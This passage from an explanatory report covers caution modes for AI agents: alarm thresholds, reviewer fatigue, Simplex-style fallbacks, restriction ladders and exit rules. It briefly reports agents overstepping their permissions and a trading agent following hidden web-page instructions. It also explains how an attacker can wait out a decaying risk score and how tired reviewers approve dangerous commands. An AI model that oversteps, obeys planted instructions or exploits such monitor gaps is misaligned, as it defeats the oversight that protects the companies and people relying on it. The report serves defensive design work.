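and raises an alarm only for scores above it. With 999 clean runs and α at 1 percent, that is the 990th score. The reasoning is simple. If the next clean run comes from the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of all 1,000, so its chance of landing in the top ten places is 1 percent. For α at 0.1 percent, the threshold would be the highest of the 999 scores. With fewer runs, no score in the sample would be high enough to give the guarantee.

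The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs, so one company's threshold may do somewhat better or worse. It covers only false alarms, not how many threats the detector will catch.

The guarantee also requires old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the company replaces its payment software, the runs are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer limits the false-alarm rate. Rajaprakash and colleagues improved their robots' alarms by adding altered runs to the calibration set, but they acknowledge that this doesn't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change.

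When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that one detector had learned, its false-alarm rate rose from 19 to 66 percent at the same threshold. In another test, on new areas of work, they used 200 new unlabeled runs to reset thresholds so that each detector would raise about as many alarms as before. This brought one detector's false-alarm rate down to between 22 and 31 percent, but another detector then caught only 12 to 27 percent of attacks. Resetting the threshold can make the number of alarms manageable again, but it doesn't make a detector better at judging runs that involve unfamiliar tools.

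### A power grid that switches controllers

In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) tested an uncertainty threshold together with the fallback it triggers. In a simulated local electricity grid, a learned controller adjusts generators, batteries and other equipment. Several neural networks predict how well its next action will turn out, and uncertainty is measured by how much they disagree. If their disagreement exceeds the threshold, a slower, conventional optimiser that keeps to the grid's modelled limits takes over.

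Zhang took the opposite approach to conformal calibration, collecting cases in which the learned controller had done much worse than a reference controller and choosing a threshold that would miss a set share of them. This limits misses but not how often the fallback runs. Zhang then tested the system on separate simulated days. The excess constraint cost is the penalty for bad voltages and overloaded lines beyond the reference controller's.

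| Share of bad calibration cases below the threshold | Days on which the fallback ran | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The trigger was only somewhat selective. It ran the fallback on 61.5 percent of days, which accounted for at least 88 percent of the excess cost. Running the fallback on the same share of days chosen at random would have removed at most about 61.5 percent of the excess cost on average. The days that set off the trigger had, on average, at least 4.6 times as much excess cost as those left to the learned controller. Lowering the threshold added another 14.3 percent of days but removed only 6 percent more of the cost, so those extra days had less excess cost than average.

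The test days included many deliberate disturbances, such as surges in demand and false sensor readings, so the fallback would presumably run less often in ordinary use. Running it often may also be acceptable on a grid, because the optimiser keeps the electricity flowing. But a company whose agent sent 61.5 percent of invoice payments to clerks would gain little from the agent.

Zhang's uncertainty score was better at finding harm than four measures of how unfamiliar the conditions were. All of them recognised unusual conditions well, with AUROCs of about 0.97 or higher. But when Zhang ranked disturbed days by each score and by excess constraint cost, the correlation was 0.46 for uncertainty and between 0.04 and 0.11 for the unfamiliarity measures. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, so even the uncertainty score was only a moderate guide to which days would go badly.

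### Reviewers who stop looking

In the calculations so far, we have assumed that a clerk responds equally well to every alarm. In practice, people pay less attention when most alarms are false, an effect clinicians call alarm fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it, with a rate of about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and testers who weren't working on their own projects had less reason to be careful. Still, real users approve 97 percent of such requests. They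 reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they can be critical when a question seems worth their time.

Reviewers also seem to become less attentive over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between their first and last tenths of reviews. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change. But reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which looks more like fading attention.

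Some people avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when short of time. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of tiredness as signs of trust.

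Hospitals have had this problem for much longer. Fewer than 23 percent of intensive-care alarms call for action, according to earlier research cited in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. That may be far better than the invoice agent's 0.9 percent. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, nurses who put the share of alarms needing no action below 30 percent averaged 27.6 on a fatigue scale, while those who put it above 70 percent averaged 35.4. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a finding that 93 percent of nurses said alarm fatigue had led to silencing or ignoring alarms. These are the nurses' own reports, so they don't show how often patients came to harm.

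If a reviewer's attention runs out, adding reviews can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each one, down to a floor of 20 percent. When a guard sent this reviewer 64 percent of an agent's actions, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57 percent when it sent all of them. Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the exact share of actions that is best to review means little, but the testers' results suggest that attention does fall in practice.

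Fatigue reduces a in the cost rule, the share of the loss that caution averts. If clerks caught only 13.6 percent of thefts, the same rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands, the €20 mode would be worth its cost only above about €16,500 instead of €2,800. At 5 percent, the threshold would be about €44,800, and the €18,400 invoice would no longer justify an alarm. Clerks checking payments may well do better than paid testers, but the company shouldn't assume they catch 80 percent without measuring it.

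The choice of threshold therefore has to account for staffing. About 1,000 alarms a month is 48 per working day, which would take one clerk all day at ten minutes each. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold by the number of alarms the staff can handle. If the company can spare a clerk for only half the day, it could raise the threshold and accept more missed threats, or keep the threshold and use a mild response that doesn't need a person every time.

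### Testing the false-alarm rate

A company that wants to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 clean runs without a single alarm. If the true rate were r, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent runs would be (1 − r)^n. For 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 percent when r is 0.1 percent:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

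For small rates, this means n must be about 3/r. If one alarm occurs during the test, the company needs about 4,750 runs to support the same claim, and with two alarms it needs about 6,300. It should also allow for bad luck, because a detector with a true rate of 0.05 percent comfortably meets the target but has only a 22 percent chance of producing no alarms in 3,000 runs.

Smaller tests can be falsely reassuring. One detector tested by Abbasi and colleagues raised no false alarms in 825 normal runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still have been about 0.4 percent, or up to 400 a month at the invoice agent's volume. The test runs must also be typical of current work and independent of each other, so replaying 300 invoices ten times provides less evidence than testing 3,000 different ones.

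Misses are harder to test because real threats are scarce. To show that a detector misses fewer than 10 percent of threats, a company would need to see it catch 29 in a row. The invoice agent would take about three months to encounter that many, even if someone could identify them all. Anthropic measured a 17 percent miss rate on only 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. A company can test more cases by planting threats, but only of kinds that somebody has already imagined.

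### When nobody knows the base rate

The figure of 10 threats a month was invented. A company might estimate the rate of ordinary invoice fraud from its records, but a caution mode is also supposed to catch threats that nobody has seen before, for which no records exist. Ho and colleagues recommend calculating precision across a plausible range of base rates, with separate estimates for different kinds of requested action. The results below apply the cost rule across a range of base rates, for a detector that catches 90 percent of threats and has a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

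| Real threats | Share of alarms that are real | Full mode pays above | Mild mode pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 8.3% | €300 | €24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | €2,800 | €224 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | €27,800 | €2,220 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | €278,000 | €22,200 |

For the €18,400 invoice, the full mode is worth using if more than about 15 tasks in a million involve a real threat, and the mild mode is worth using if more than about 1.2 in a million do. The company only has to judge whether the true rate is likely to be above or below these figures. If its guesses range from 2 to 100 in a million, the mild mode is worth using across the whole range, but the full mode is worth using only if the true rate is above about 15 in a million.

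If the company finds no real threats in a month of 100,000 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 by the 3/n rule. That is twice the rate at which the full mode breaks even on this invoice, so a month without threats does little to show whether the full mode is worthwhile. The 3/n bound also assumes that the company would have noticed any threat its detector missed.

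## Choosing what the agent may do while cautious

Once a company has set its alarm threshold, it has to decide what the agent may still do after an alarm. This decision largely determines two quantities in the cost rule for thresholds, the cost of caution and the share of the loss that caution averts. Engineers who build aircraft and robots faced the same problem long before language-model agents existed. Their main solution is to keep a simple, proven fallback ready and switch to it while it can still help.

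### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" is about the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the work, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A safe controller does much less, often only stopping the machine. A monitor selects which controller is in charge.

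Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, change or delete items. A short verified check then tests whether the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is right whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that a person could do the fast program's job.

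Engineers can't check most commands to a machine this way, because they often can't tell whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha's monitor uses a weaker test. It accepts a command u in state x if

$$f(x,u) \in R$$

where f(x,u) is the state the command leads to and R is the set of states from which the safe controller can recover. If a command might take the machine outside R, the monitor rejects it. Otherwise the capable controller gets the benefit of the doubt.

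A warehouse cart that travels at up to 4 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 4²/(2 × 2), or 4 metres, to stop from full speed. If its monitor checks ten times a second, the cart can travel another 0.4 metres between checks, so the monitor must apply the brakes while a wall ahead is at least 4.4 metres away. If the monitor waits until the wall is 3 metres away, a cart at full speed will hit it even if the brakes work as designed.

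Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had already been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify, and all three matter for the invoice agent:

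- Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part. A restriction that exists only in the agent's prompt fails this test, because a confused agent may ignore it. The payment software has to enforce it.
- The simple part must run on time. A block on payments is useless if it takes effect after the next batch has gone to the bank.
- The simple part must work despite the fault. A fallback that looks up the right account in the faulty register won't.

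In this architecture, the capable controller has only as much freedom as R allows, and a cautious estimate of R makes the monitor step in too often, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. Their design for mobile robots gives the capable controller more freedom by keeping several safe controllers and switching between them according to the situation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant in which the safe controller passes some information to the capable controller to avoid unnecessary fallbacks. Simplex is still in use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), for example, makes it the basis for protecting machines with learned components while they operate.

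Such methods are harder to apply to language-model agents. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt them to agents that fail through faulty reasoning and broken protocols rather than broken hardware. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) requires changes that agents propose to cloud systems to pass a similar gate. The gate enforces its procedure, but the judgement about whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic.

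The main difficulty is finding R, the set of states from which the system can recover. An engineer can calculate a cart's braking distance, but no equation gives the recoverable states of an accounts department. The nearest substitute is whether an action can be reversed, so the monitor has to act before the €18,400 payment goes out, even if waiting would give it better evidence.

### Keeping a way out open

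A fallback can be dangerous at the moment the agent needs it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision system fails. Landing, which seems the obvious response, would be dangerous if the drone were above a busy road.

Their solution builds on model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At every step, their controller plans two routes, one towards the goal and the other into a "recovery set", a region where the drone can stay safe without its vision system. Both routes must start with the same move, so after making it the drone can still continue towards the goal or, if the vision system has just failed, follow the rest of the route into the recovery set.

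In a simulation, a drone had to cross a road with safe landing areas on both sides. It kept the near side within reach, slowed down, and committed to the far side only when it had found a way across. Another drone planned its fallback only after a failure, and it had to land on the road. The first drone was safer partly because of how it flew before anything went wrong.

The researchers also simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft estimated its position with a neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In a demonstration without a fallback, rain spoiled the estimates and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which doesn't require vision. The researchers used 100 runs to set the alarm threshold, then tested the system on 900 more in varied weather. With the risk limit at 10 percent, the aircraft never left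 the runway. In over 80 percent of the runs in which it braked, it would otherwise have left the runway.

The researchers calibrated the threshold to limit misses, so they needed examples of failure, at least ten for a 10 percent limit. As with thresholds set from clean runs, the guarantee no longer holds when conditions change.

### Giving a slower judge time to think

The 2023 controller triggers its fallback on every alarm, even when the surprise is harmless. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) adds a second check. Its system, AESOP, has a fast detector much like the one on the robot arm, except that it compares text descriptions of the scene instead of images. This takes a fraction of a second on the drone's own computer. If the scene looks unfamiliar, a slower language model reads the description and either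 dismisses the anomaly or picks a fallback.

The drone keeps moving while the language model works, and a landing area that was within reach at the alarm may be out of reach when the answer comes. AESOP therefore plans a route to each fallback and makes all these routes identical for as long as the model might need:

$$u_k^{(i)} = u_k^{(j)} \quad \text{for the first } K \text{ steps and all fallbacks } i, j$$

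Here u_k^(i) is the command at step k on the route to fallback i, and K is the longest time the language model should take. The drone can follow the common stretch without knowing which fallback the model will choose. The drone usually slows down during this stretch. If the model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the drone returns to its task.

In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the landing area that the language model had chosen. The 2023 method, which keeps a fallback available but doesn't account for the model's delay, succeeded in 23 percent of scenarios. A drone that looked for an escape route only after the danger was known succeeded in 15 percent.

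These figures don't measure how well the model chose, which the researchers tested separately using text descriptions of what an air taxi might encounter. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89 percent of dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of harmless ones. Current models would probably do better.

The assumed delay is a bigger weakness. The simulation allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to respond, but when the researchers timed GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning from the drone's computer, it took 18.9 seconds on average. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would travel about 4 metres in the assumed time and about 47 metres in the measured time. For flights with a real drone, the researchers used GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds on average. The system ignored an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, diverted to another landing pad when a second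 drone occupied the first, and sent the drone to a holding zone when both pads were taken. Sinha and colleagues leave open what the drone should do if the answer comes too late.

For the invoice agent, the slow judge is a clerk. Suppose clerks answer within two hours and the bank stops accepting same-day payments at 17:00. If an alarm comes at 14:00, the agent can wait for an answer and still pay on time. If it comes at 16:30, the answer may arrive too late. A company that wants time for both the answer and the payment should have the agent check its records well before the deadline, much as the drone slows down before it reaches the road.

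### A ladder of restrictions for software agents

A company can define several levels of caution for its agent in advance. A reasonable set has five, from least to most restrictive: extra checks, reversible actions only, read-only access, proposals for human approval, and a full stop.

With extra checks, the agent keeps its permissions but must confirm each payment in another way before sending it. For the €18,400 invoice, it could compare both account numbers with the one on the supplier's last ten paid invoices. This takes seconds and needs no clerk, so under the cost rule it is worthwhile even for fairly small payments. The check helps only if it uses a source that the anomaly hasn't put in doubt. Querying the register a third time would add little. The bank's own list of past payments is a better source because it is much harder for a thief to alter.

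On the second rung, the agent takes only reversible actions, as in the opening example, where it drafts payments but sends none. The company has to sort the agent's tools by reversibility beforehand, and some are easy to misjudge. The agent can cancel a scheduled payment only until the bank's cut-off time. It can never take back an email accusing a supplier of fraud. The agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's notice couldn't reverse the removal of a customer from a waiting list, though that looks like an ordinary edit.

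With read-only access, the agent can't save even a draft, but it can still collect the contract, the past payments and both register entries so that the clerk starts with the evidence. Read-only access is suitable when the doubt is about the agent itself, because a confused agent may leave false notes that staff later rely on. It still carries some risk, since an attacker could trick the agent into leaking a supplier's bank details in a web search, so the company should also limit where the agent can send its queries.

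On the fourth rung, the agent proposes each step and a person approves it. The agent might propose paying €18,400 to the account ending in 0926 and attach the two conflicting records. The supplier could then be paid the same day, which read-only access would prevent. This rung is less strict in that respect than the one below it, but it takes far more staff time, and tired clerks may approve proposals without reading them.

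An approval should also cover one exact payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a design in which the software computes a short code from the payment's details when it authorises the payment, computes it again just before sending the money, and refuses to go ahead if the codes differ. An agent with approval to pay 0926 couldn't use it to pay 4471. The design's prototype doesn't include this feature.

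A full stop suspends the agent and blocks its credentials. At 100,000 tasks a month, this delays nearly 5,000 tasks for each working day it lasts. Stopping halfway through a task can also leave the records inconsistent. If the agent has marked an invoice as paid but not yet sent the money, the supplier may wait weeks before anyone notices. The software should therefore finish or undo any steps that belong together before it suspends the agent.

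The company can choose a rung according to what the anomaly puts in doubt, and doesn't have to start at the lowest and work upwards. Two account numbers for one supplier are a reason to hold payments to that supplier. A dozen such conflicts suggest a problem with the whole register, so the company should hold payments to everyone whose details come from it. If the agent starts contradicting itself about what it has read, its notes and drafts are in doubt as well, so read-only access is a better choice.

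### Narrowing a trading agent's authority

The November 2026 design that includes the payment code also shows how software can move an agent between such levels without a diagnosis. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, the owner of a trading agent sets a ceiling on what it may ever do. Below that ceiling, its authority depends on evidence that it can be trusted, such as test results. The evidence that counts at time t is

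$$E_t^* = \{e \in E_t : \text{Valid}(e,t) \text{ and } \text{Applicable}(e,X_t)\}$$

where E_t is all the available evidence and X_t is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test carried out in calm markets may still be valid during a crash, in the sense that it is genuine and hasn't expired. But it no longer applies, because it says little about how the agent trades in a crash. The owner's policy then determines which permissions the agent loses.

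In one experiment, the agent's model, prompt, tools and credentials stayed the same while the simulated market moved into conditions that the agent's tests hadn't covered.

| | Familiar market | Unfamiliar market |
|---|---|---|
| Largest order | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Trading with real money | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Placing orders | The agent places them itself | The agent proposes simulated orders |

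When the market returned to familiar conditions, the agent got its authority back. It had lost that authority because the evidence no longer supported its earlier permissions, not because the software had found it faulty. In another experiment, two owners with different policies faced the same change. The cautious owner's agent lost permission to make real trades, while the other owner's agent kept it with a limit of $5,000. Owners differ in how much risk they will accept, so the evidence alone doesn't determine how much authority an agent should keep.

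The design handles odd behaviour in the same way. Suppose a trading agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions, and a monitor detects that its actions increasingly follow such instructions instead of its task. The software doesn't need to determine whether the model is "confused" or "poisoned". The agent loses the right to trade on its own, but it can continue its analysis and propose orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. This is very close to a diffuse caution mode, but nobody has tested this part of the design.

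Orders that the agent placed before the alarm need separate treatment. The agent may place an order with permission at 10:00 and lose that permission at 10:10, while the order waits in a queue and reaches the broker at 10:20. The design therefore numbers each version of the agent's authority and attaches that number, called an epoch, to every order. If the authority changes while an order from epoch 41 is waiting, the epoch becomes 42 and the gateway in front of the broker rejects the order, which then needs a new authorisation.

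The same rule would help with invoices that the agent approved in the morning for an afternoon batch. But the prototype keeps one epoch for all of an agent's permissions, so any change invalidates every waiting order, including harmless ones. Restoring the permissions creates another epoch and doesn't revive the old orders, so a company would have to plan for a rush of new authorisations after each alarm.

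In the experiment, the gateway rejected an outdated order, and the simulated broker never received it. But the experimenter sent the order directly to the gateway, so it never waited in a queue. The experiment also had no outside broker, so it could not test a race with one. With a real broker or bank, authority might change after the gateway's check but before the other firm accepts the order, and a later change of epoch cannot undo an accepted order.

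The experiments checked whether the software followed its rules in one simulated trading system. They didn't measure how much money the restrictions would save or how many good trades they would block. The software responds only to changes that it detects and its designers have linked to the agent's permissions. If nobody had listed market conditions as relevant, the agent would have kept its $10,000 limit throughout.

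### When stopping does harm

Stopping, the usual last resort, isn't always safe. In the 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano warned that stopping a misbehaving model to retrain it might not be enough in some high-stakes situations, because "a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe". The post gives no example, but this could apply to a system that balances a power grid or controls a ventilator. Christiano also noted that people may be unable to supervise a case properly even after the detector has flagged it. Sending proposals to a clerk wouldn't help much then.

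A simulation can hide the danger of stopping if it counts every stop as a success. In the taxiing experiment, an aircraft counted as safe if it stood still on the runway. At a working airport, stopping there could cause a collision because another aircraft might be about to land.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a fallback can injure someone. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but it struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 6 metres. She was seriously hurt.

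Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because it gets the car and its passengers out of traffic. According to Cruise's recall notice, filed the following month and covering 950 vehicles, the software chose to pull over because it had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was in such a case.

The crash supports one of the arguments for a caution mode. The car acted on a wrong diagnosis, and staying still until a person had looked under it would have been much better. But a rule that the car must always stay still would cause harm in places such as a railway crossing or the front of a fire station. Waymo's robotaxis blocked junctions in San Francisco when they stopped during a power cut in December 2025.

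Suppose an alarm has two possible causes and the agent can't tell them apart. If moving does serious harm under one and staying does serious harm under the other, neither response is safe under both. A better detector might separate the causes, but a caution mode is for cases where it hasn't yet done so. The designers can make this situation rarer, for example by keeping a car off a railway crossing until there is room on the far side. When that fails, they have to choose the response with the smaller expected harm.

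### Checking a fallback against each cause

A company can check its fallbacks by estimating what each would cost under every plausible cause of an alarm. Suppose that if an attack caused the conflicting account numbers, the thief has changed the details of three suppliers. They are due €36,400 in total today, including the €18,400 invoice. The figures below are also invented.

| Cause | Carry on | Hold this payment | Hold payments to all recently changed accounts | Stop the agent for a day |
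|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the register | €100 | €20 | €150 | €2,000 |
| Attack | €36,400 | €18,020 | €150 | €2,000 |
| Planned test | €0 | €20 | €150 | €2,000 |
| Agent's own error | €300 | €20 | €150 | €2,000 |

Holding only this payment is cheap, but it leaves €18,000 exposed if there is an attack. Stopping the agent protects all the money but is expensive. Holding payments to every recently changed account costs €150 whatever the cause, so it has the lowest worst-case cost. It also has the lowest average cost if at least about 0.7 percent of such alarms come from attacks; below that rate, holding only this payment is cheaper on average. In the earlier calculation, 0.9 percent of the detector's alarms were real. At that rate, the wider hold would cost €150 on average and the single hold €182.

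This result can change if one of the other payments in the wider hold is urgent. Say the firm that supplies electricity to the company's cold store has sent a final demand, and delaying payment by a day would spoil €30,000 of stock. The wider hold and the full stop would then each cost more than €30,000, whatever caused the anomaly. The company could keep the wider hold but send urgent payments straight to a clerk, with a second person to ring if the clerk hasn't answered within an hour. To find such cases, the company has to ask who depends on each action the fallback blocks and how long they can wait.

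The table should also cover errors in whatever the fallback relies on. The drone's recovery plan avoids the vision system because that is the part in doubt, but Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre depended on the car's judgement of what it had hit. If engineers had included a row for "the car has misjudged the collision", they would have had to consider that a person might be under the vehicle. For the invoice agent, the equivalent row might be "the list of recently changed accounts is wrong". A thief who can edit the register may also be able to edit the dates in it, so the company should take that list from a separate log.

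Estimates like these can miss practical problems, so the company should also test the fallback. It could plant a bug, a forged account and a mistaken supplier name, one at a time, in a copy of its payment system. Each time, it could set off the alarm by hand and let the fallback run for a full day. Staff could then count the payments that went to the wrong account, went out twice or never went out. They should repeat the test with the alarm going off halfway through a payment, and again with no clerk available.

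No test can include causes that nobody has thought of, but the company can still prefer fallbacks that do limited damage when they are wrong. If the agent holds a payment by mistake, a clerk can release it the next morning, but if it deletes a supplier's record, someone may have to rebuild the record from old paperwork.

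## Deciding when caution ends

The clerk in the invoice example ended the caution by phoning the supplier. The company gets about 1,000 alarms a month, nearly all of them false, so it may not want to require a phone call every time. It needs a rule for when the agent returns to normal operation. Engineers have several such rules and often combine them.

| Exit rule | Caution ends when | Main drawback |
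|---|---|---|
| Timer | A fixed time has passed since the last alarm | It can run out before anyone has looked |
| Decaying score | A risk score that shrinks each round falls below a threshold | The wait is predictable |
| Hysteresis | The signal falls below an exit threshold that is lower than the entry threshold | A signal that settles between the two keeps the agent cautious |
| Minimum stay | The agent has spent a set time in the mode and the signal is clear | Every false alarm costs at least that much time |
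| Latch | A reviewer clears it | Work stays blocked if no reviewer comes |

### Timers and fading scores

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for agents in which each sign of risk expires automatically after a set time. As these signs add up, the software first warns the model about suspicious instructions, then blocks high-risk tools, and finally stops the agent from creating sub-agents. The monitor in *ClawSentry* (2026) counts recent high-risk events and drops those older than a configurable limit, which was 300 seconds in benchmark mode.

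A timer runs out whether or not anyone has investigated. If two account numbers conflict at 18:00 on a Friday and the timer runs for 12 hours, the agent can send the €18,400 at 06:00 on Saturday, before any clerk has seen the conflict.

Frequent false alarms can also keep an agent cautious almost all the time. The invoice agent's detector raises about 48 alarms in an eight-hour working day, or six an hour. Suppose each alarm restarts a one-hour timer for the whole agent. If alarms arrive at random, the chance that none has come in the past hour is e^−6, so the agent operates normally about 0.25 percent of the time. Separate timers for each supplier work much better. With 500 suppliers and alarms spread evenly among them, each supplier's payments are on hold about 1.2 percent of the time.

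A decaying score loses a fixed proportion of its value each round, where a round is one pass through the agent's work. Say the conflict gives the invoice agent a risk score of 0.9, the score shrinks by a fifth each round, and payments stay blocked while it is 0.3 or more. The next five values are 0.72, 0.58, 0.46, 0.37 and 0.29, so the agent can pay again after five rounds. In general, if evidence of strength ρ arrives once and the score keeps a share γ of its value each round, it falls below the threshold θ after

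$$k^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(\rho/\theta)}{\ln(1/\gamma)} \right\rfloor + 1$$

rounds. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, prove this and point out that the length of the job doesn't appear in the formula. An attacker who can wait five rounds gets the rest of the job free, whether it lasts ten rounds or 10,000. Slower decay only postpones this. If the score lost 1 percent a round, the wait would be 110 rounds.

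Letting the score decay makes sense when a quiet round is evidence that nothing is wrong. In the earlier cumulative-sum example, a clean record check is 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, times as likely if the register has been tampered with as if it is sound, so it cuts the odds of tampering by nearly a fifth, much as the score shrinks each round. But a thief who has changed one record and is waiting for the money causes no further conflicts. A clean check is then equally likely with or without the thief, so it shouldn't lower the odds of tampering.

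The end of caution can also depend on the agent's good behaviour. In *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8. An anomaly reduces it by 30 percent, and each normal outcome closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1. Two anomalies in a row bring the score to 0.392, and the agent loses its permission to change anything. A third brings it to 0.274, and the software isolates the agent.

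Recovery is slow by comparison. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so one anomaly at the start blocks payments until the agent has had 79 normal outcomes. If one in every 100 outcomes were a false alarm, evenly spaced, the agent would be unable to pay anyone about 70 percent of the time. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested under 23 settings how many anomalies it takes to isolate an agent, but they did not test how long an agent takes to recover. Good behaviour under restrictions may also prove little, because an agent that has looked up 79 records correctly could still pay the wrong account.

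### Rapid switching between modes

If the same threshold starts and ends caution, the agent may switch back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Suppose payments stop whenever the risk score is 0.5 or more, and six readings in a row are 0.48, 0.53, 0.47, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51. The agent changes mode five times although the evidence has hardly changed, and it sends any payment that is due at the third or fifth reading. In the trading design described earlier, each change would also invalidate every waiting order.

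Hysteresis prevents this. If the agent becomes cautious at 0.5 and returns to normal only below 0.3, the same six readings cause one change of mode. The gap needs to be wider than the signal's ordinary fluctuations, but a very wide gap can keep the agent cautious indefinitely, as when the score for a harmless but unusual supplier settles at 0.35.

Robot designers often use a minimum stay instead. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, applied the Simplex architecture to a delivery robot that has to keep within a metre of its path. Once the simpler controller has taken over, the learned one gets control back only if its next move is safe and

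$$t \ge t_{HA} + T_d$$

where t_HA is the time of the switch and T_d is the minimum stay. The stay gives the simpler controller time to steady the robot. Without it, rapid alternation can make a robot unstable even if each controller would keep it steady alone.

A fixed period under the simpler controller can be longer than necessary. In their 2026 design, Jäger and colleagues replaced it with a check on the robot's state. They combine the robot's distance from the path and its error in direction into a single number, V, and calculate a limit c below which the simpler controller is sure to bring the robot back on course. The learned controller resumes when V ≤ αc, where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, V must be no more than half of c, so a small bump doesn't immediately trigger a switch back to the simpler controller.

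*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a forecast to help decide when the main controller resumes control. It resumes only if the current safety margin would last at least m more steps at its present rate of change. A cart whose 4-metre margin shrinks by 0.5 metres a step has eight steps left, so it passes this test if m is 5 but not if m is 10.

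That forecast can be rough because returning too early doesn't make the machine unsafe. The monitor will hand control back to the fallback while the fallback can still help. An invoice agent may not be able to correct an early return, because its first action after leaving the caution mode could be to send the €18,400, and another alarm won't recover the money.

### A latch for broken rules

The main evidence on exit rules for language-model agents comes from LoopHarness, a defence that Wu and colleagues built for agents that work through many jobs in a row without supervision. Most safeguards start afresh with each job, so a warning during one has no effect on the next. LoopHarness carries a risk score from round to round:

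$$\Xi_i = \max(r_i,\ \gamma_i\,\Xi_{i-1})$$

Here r_i is the strongest evidence of an attack in round i. Normally γ_i is below 1, so old evidence fades. Once LoopHarness detects a violation of its rules, γ_i becomes 1 for the rest of the session, so the score can't fall. Violations include resubmitting rejected work without a new approval, marking a stored note as trusted without a signed authorisation, and tampering with a tool's description. A high risk score alone doesn't fix γ_i at 1.

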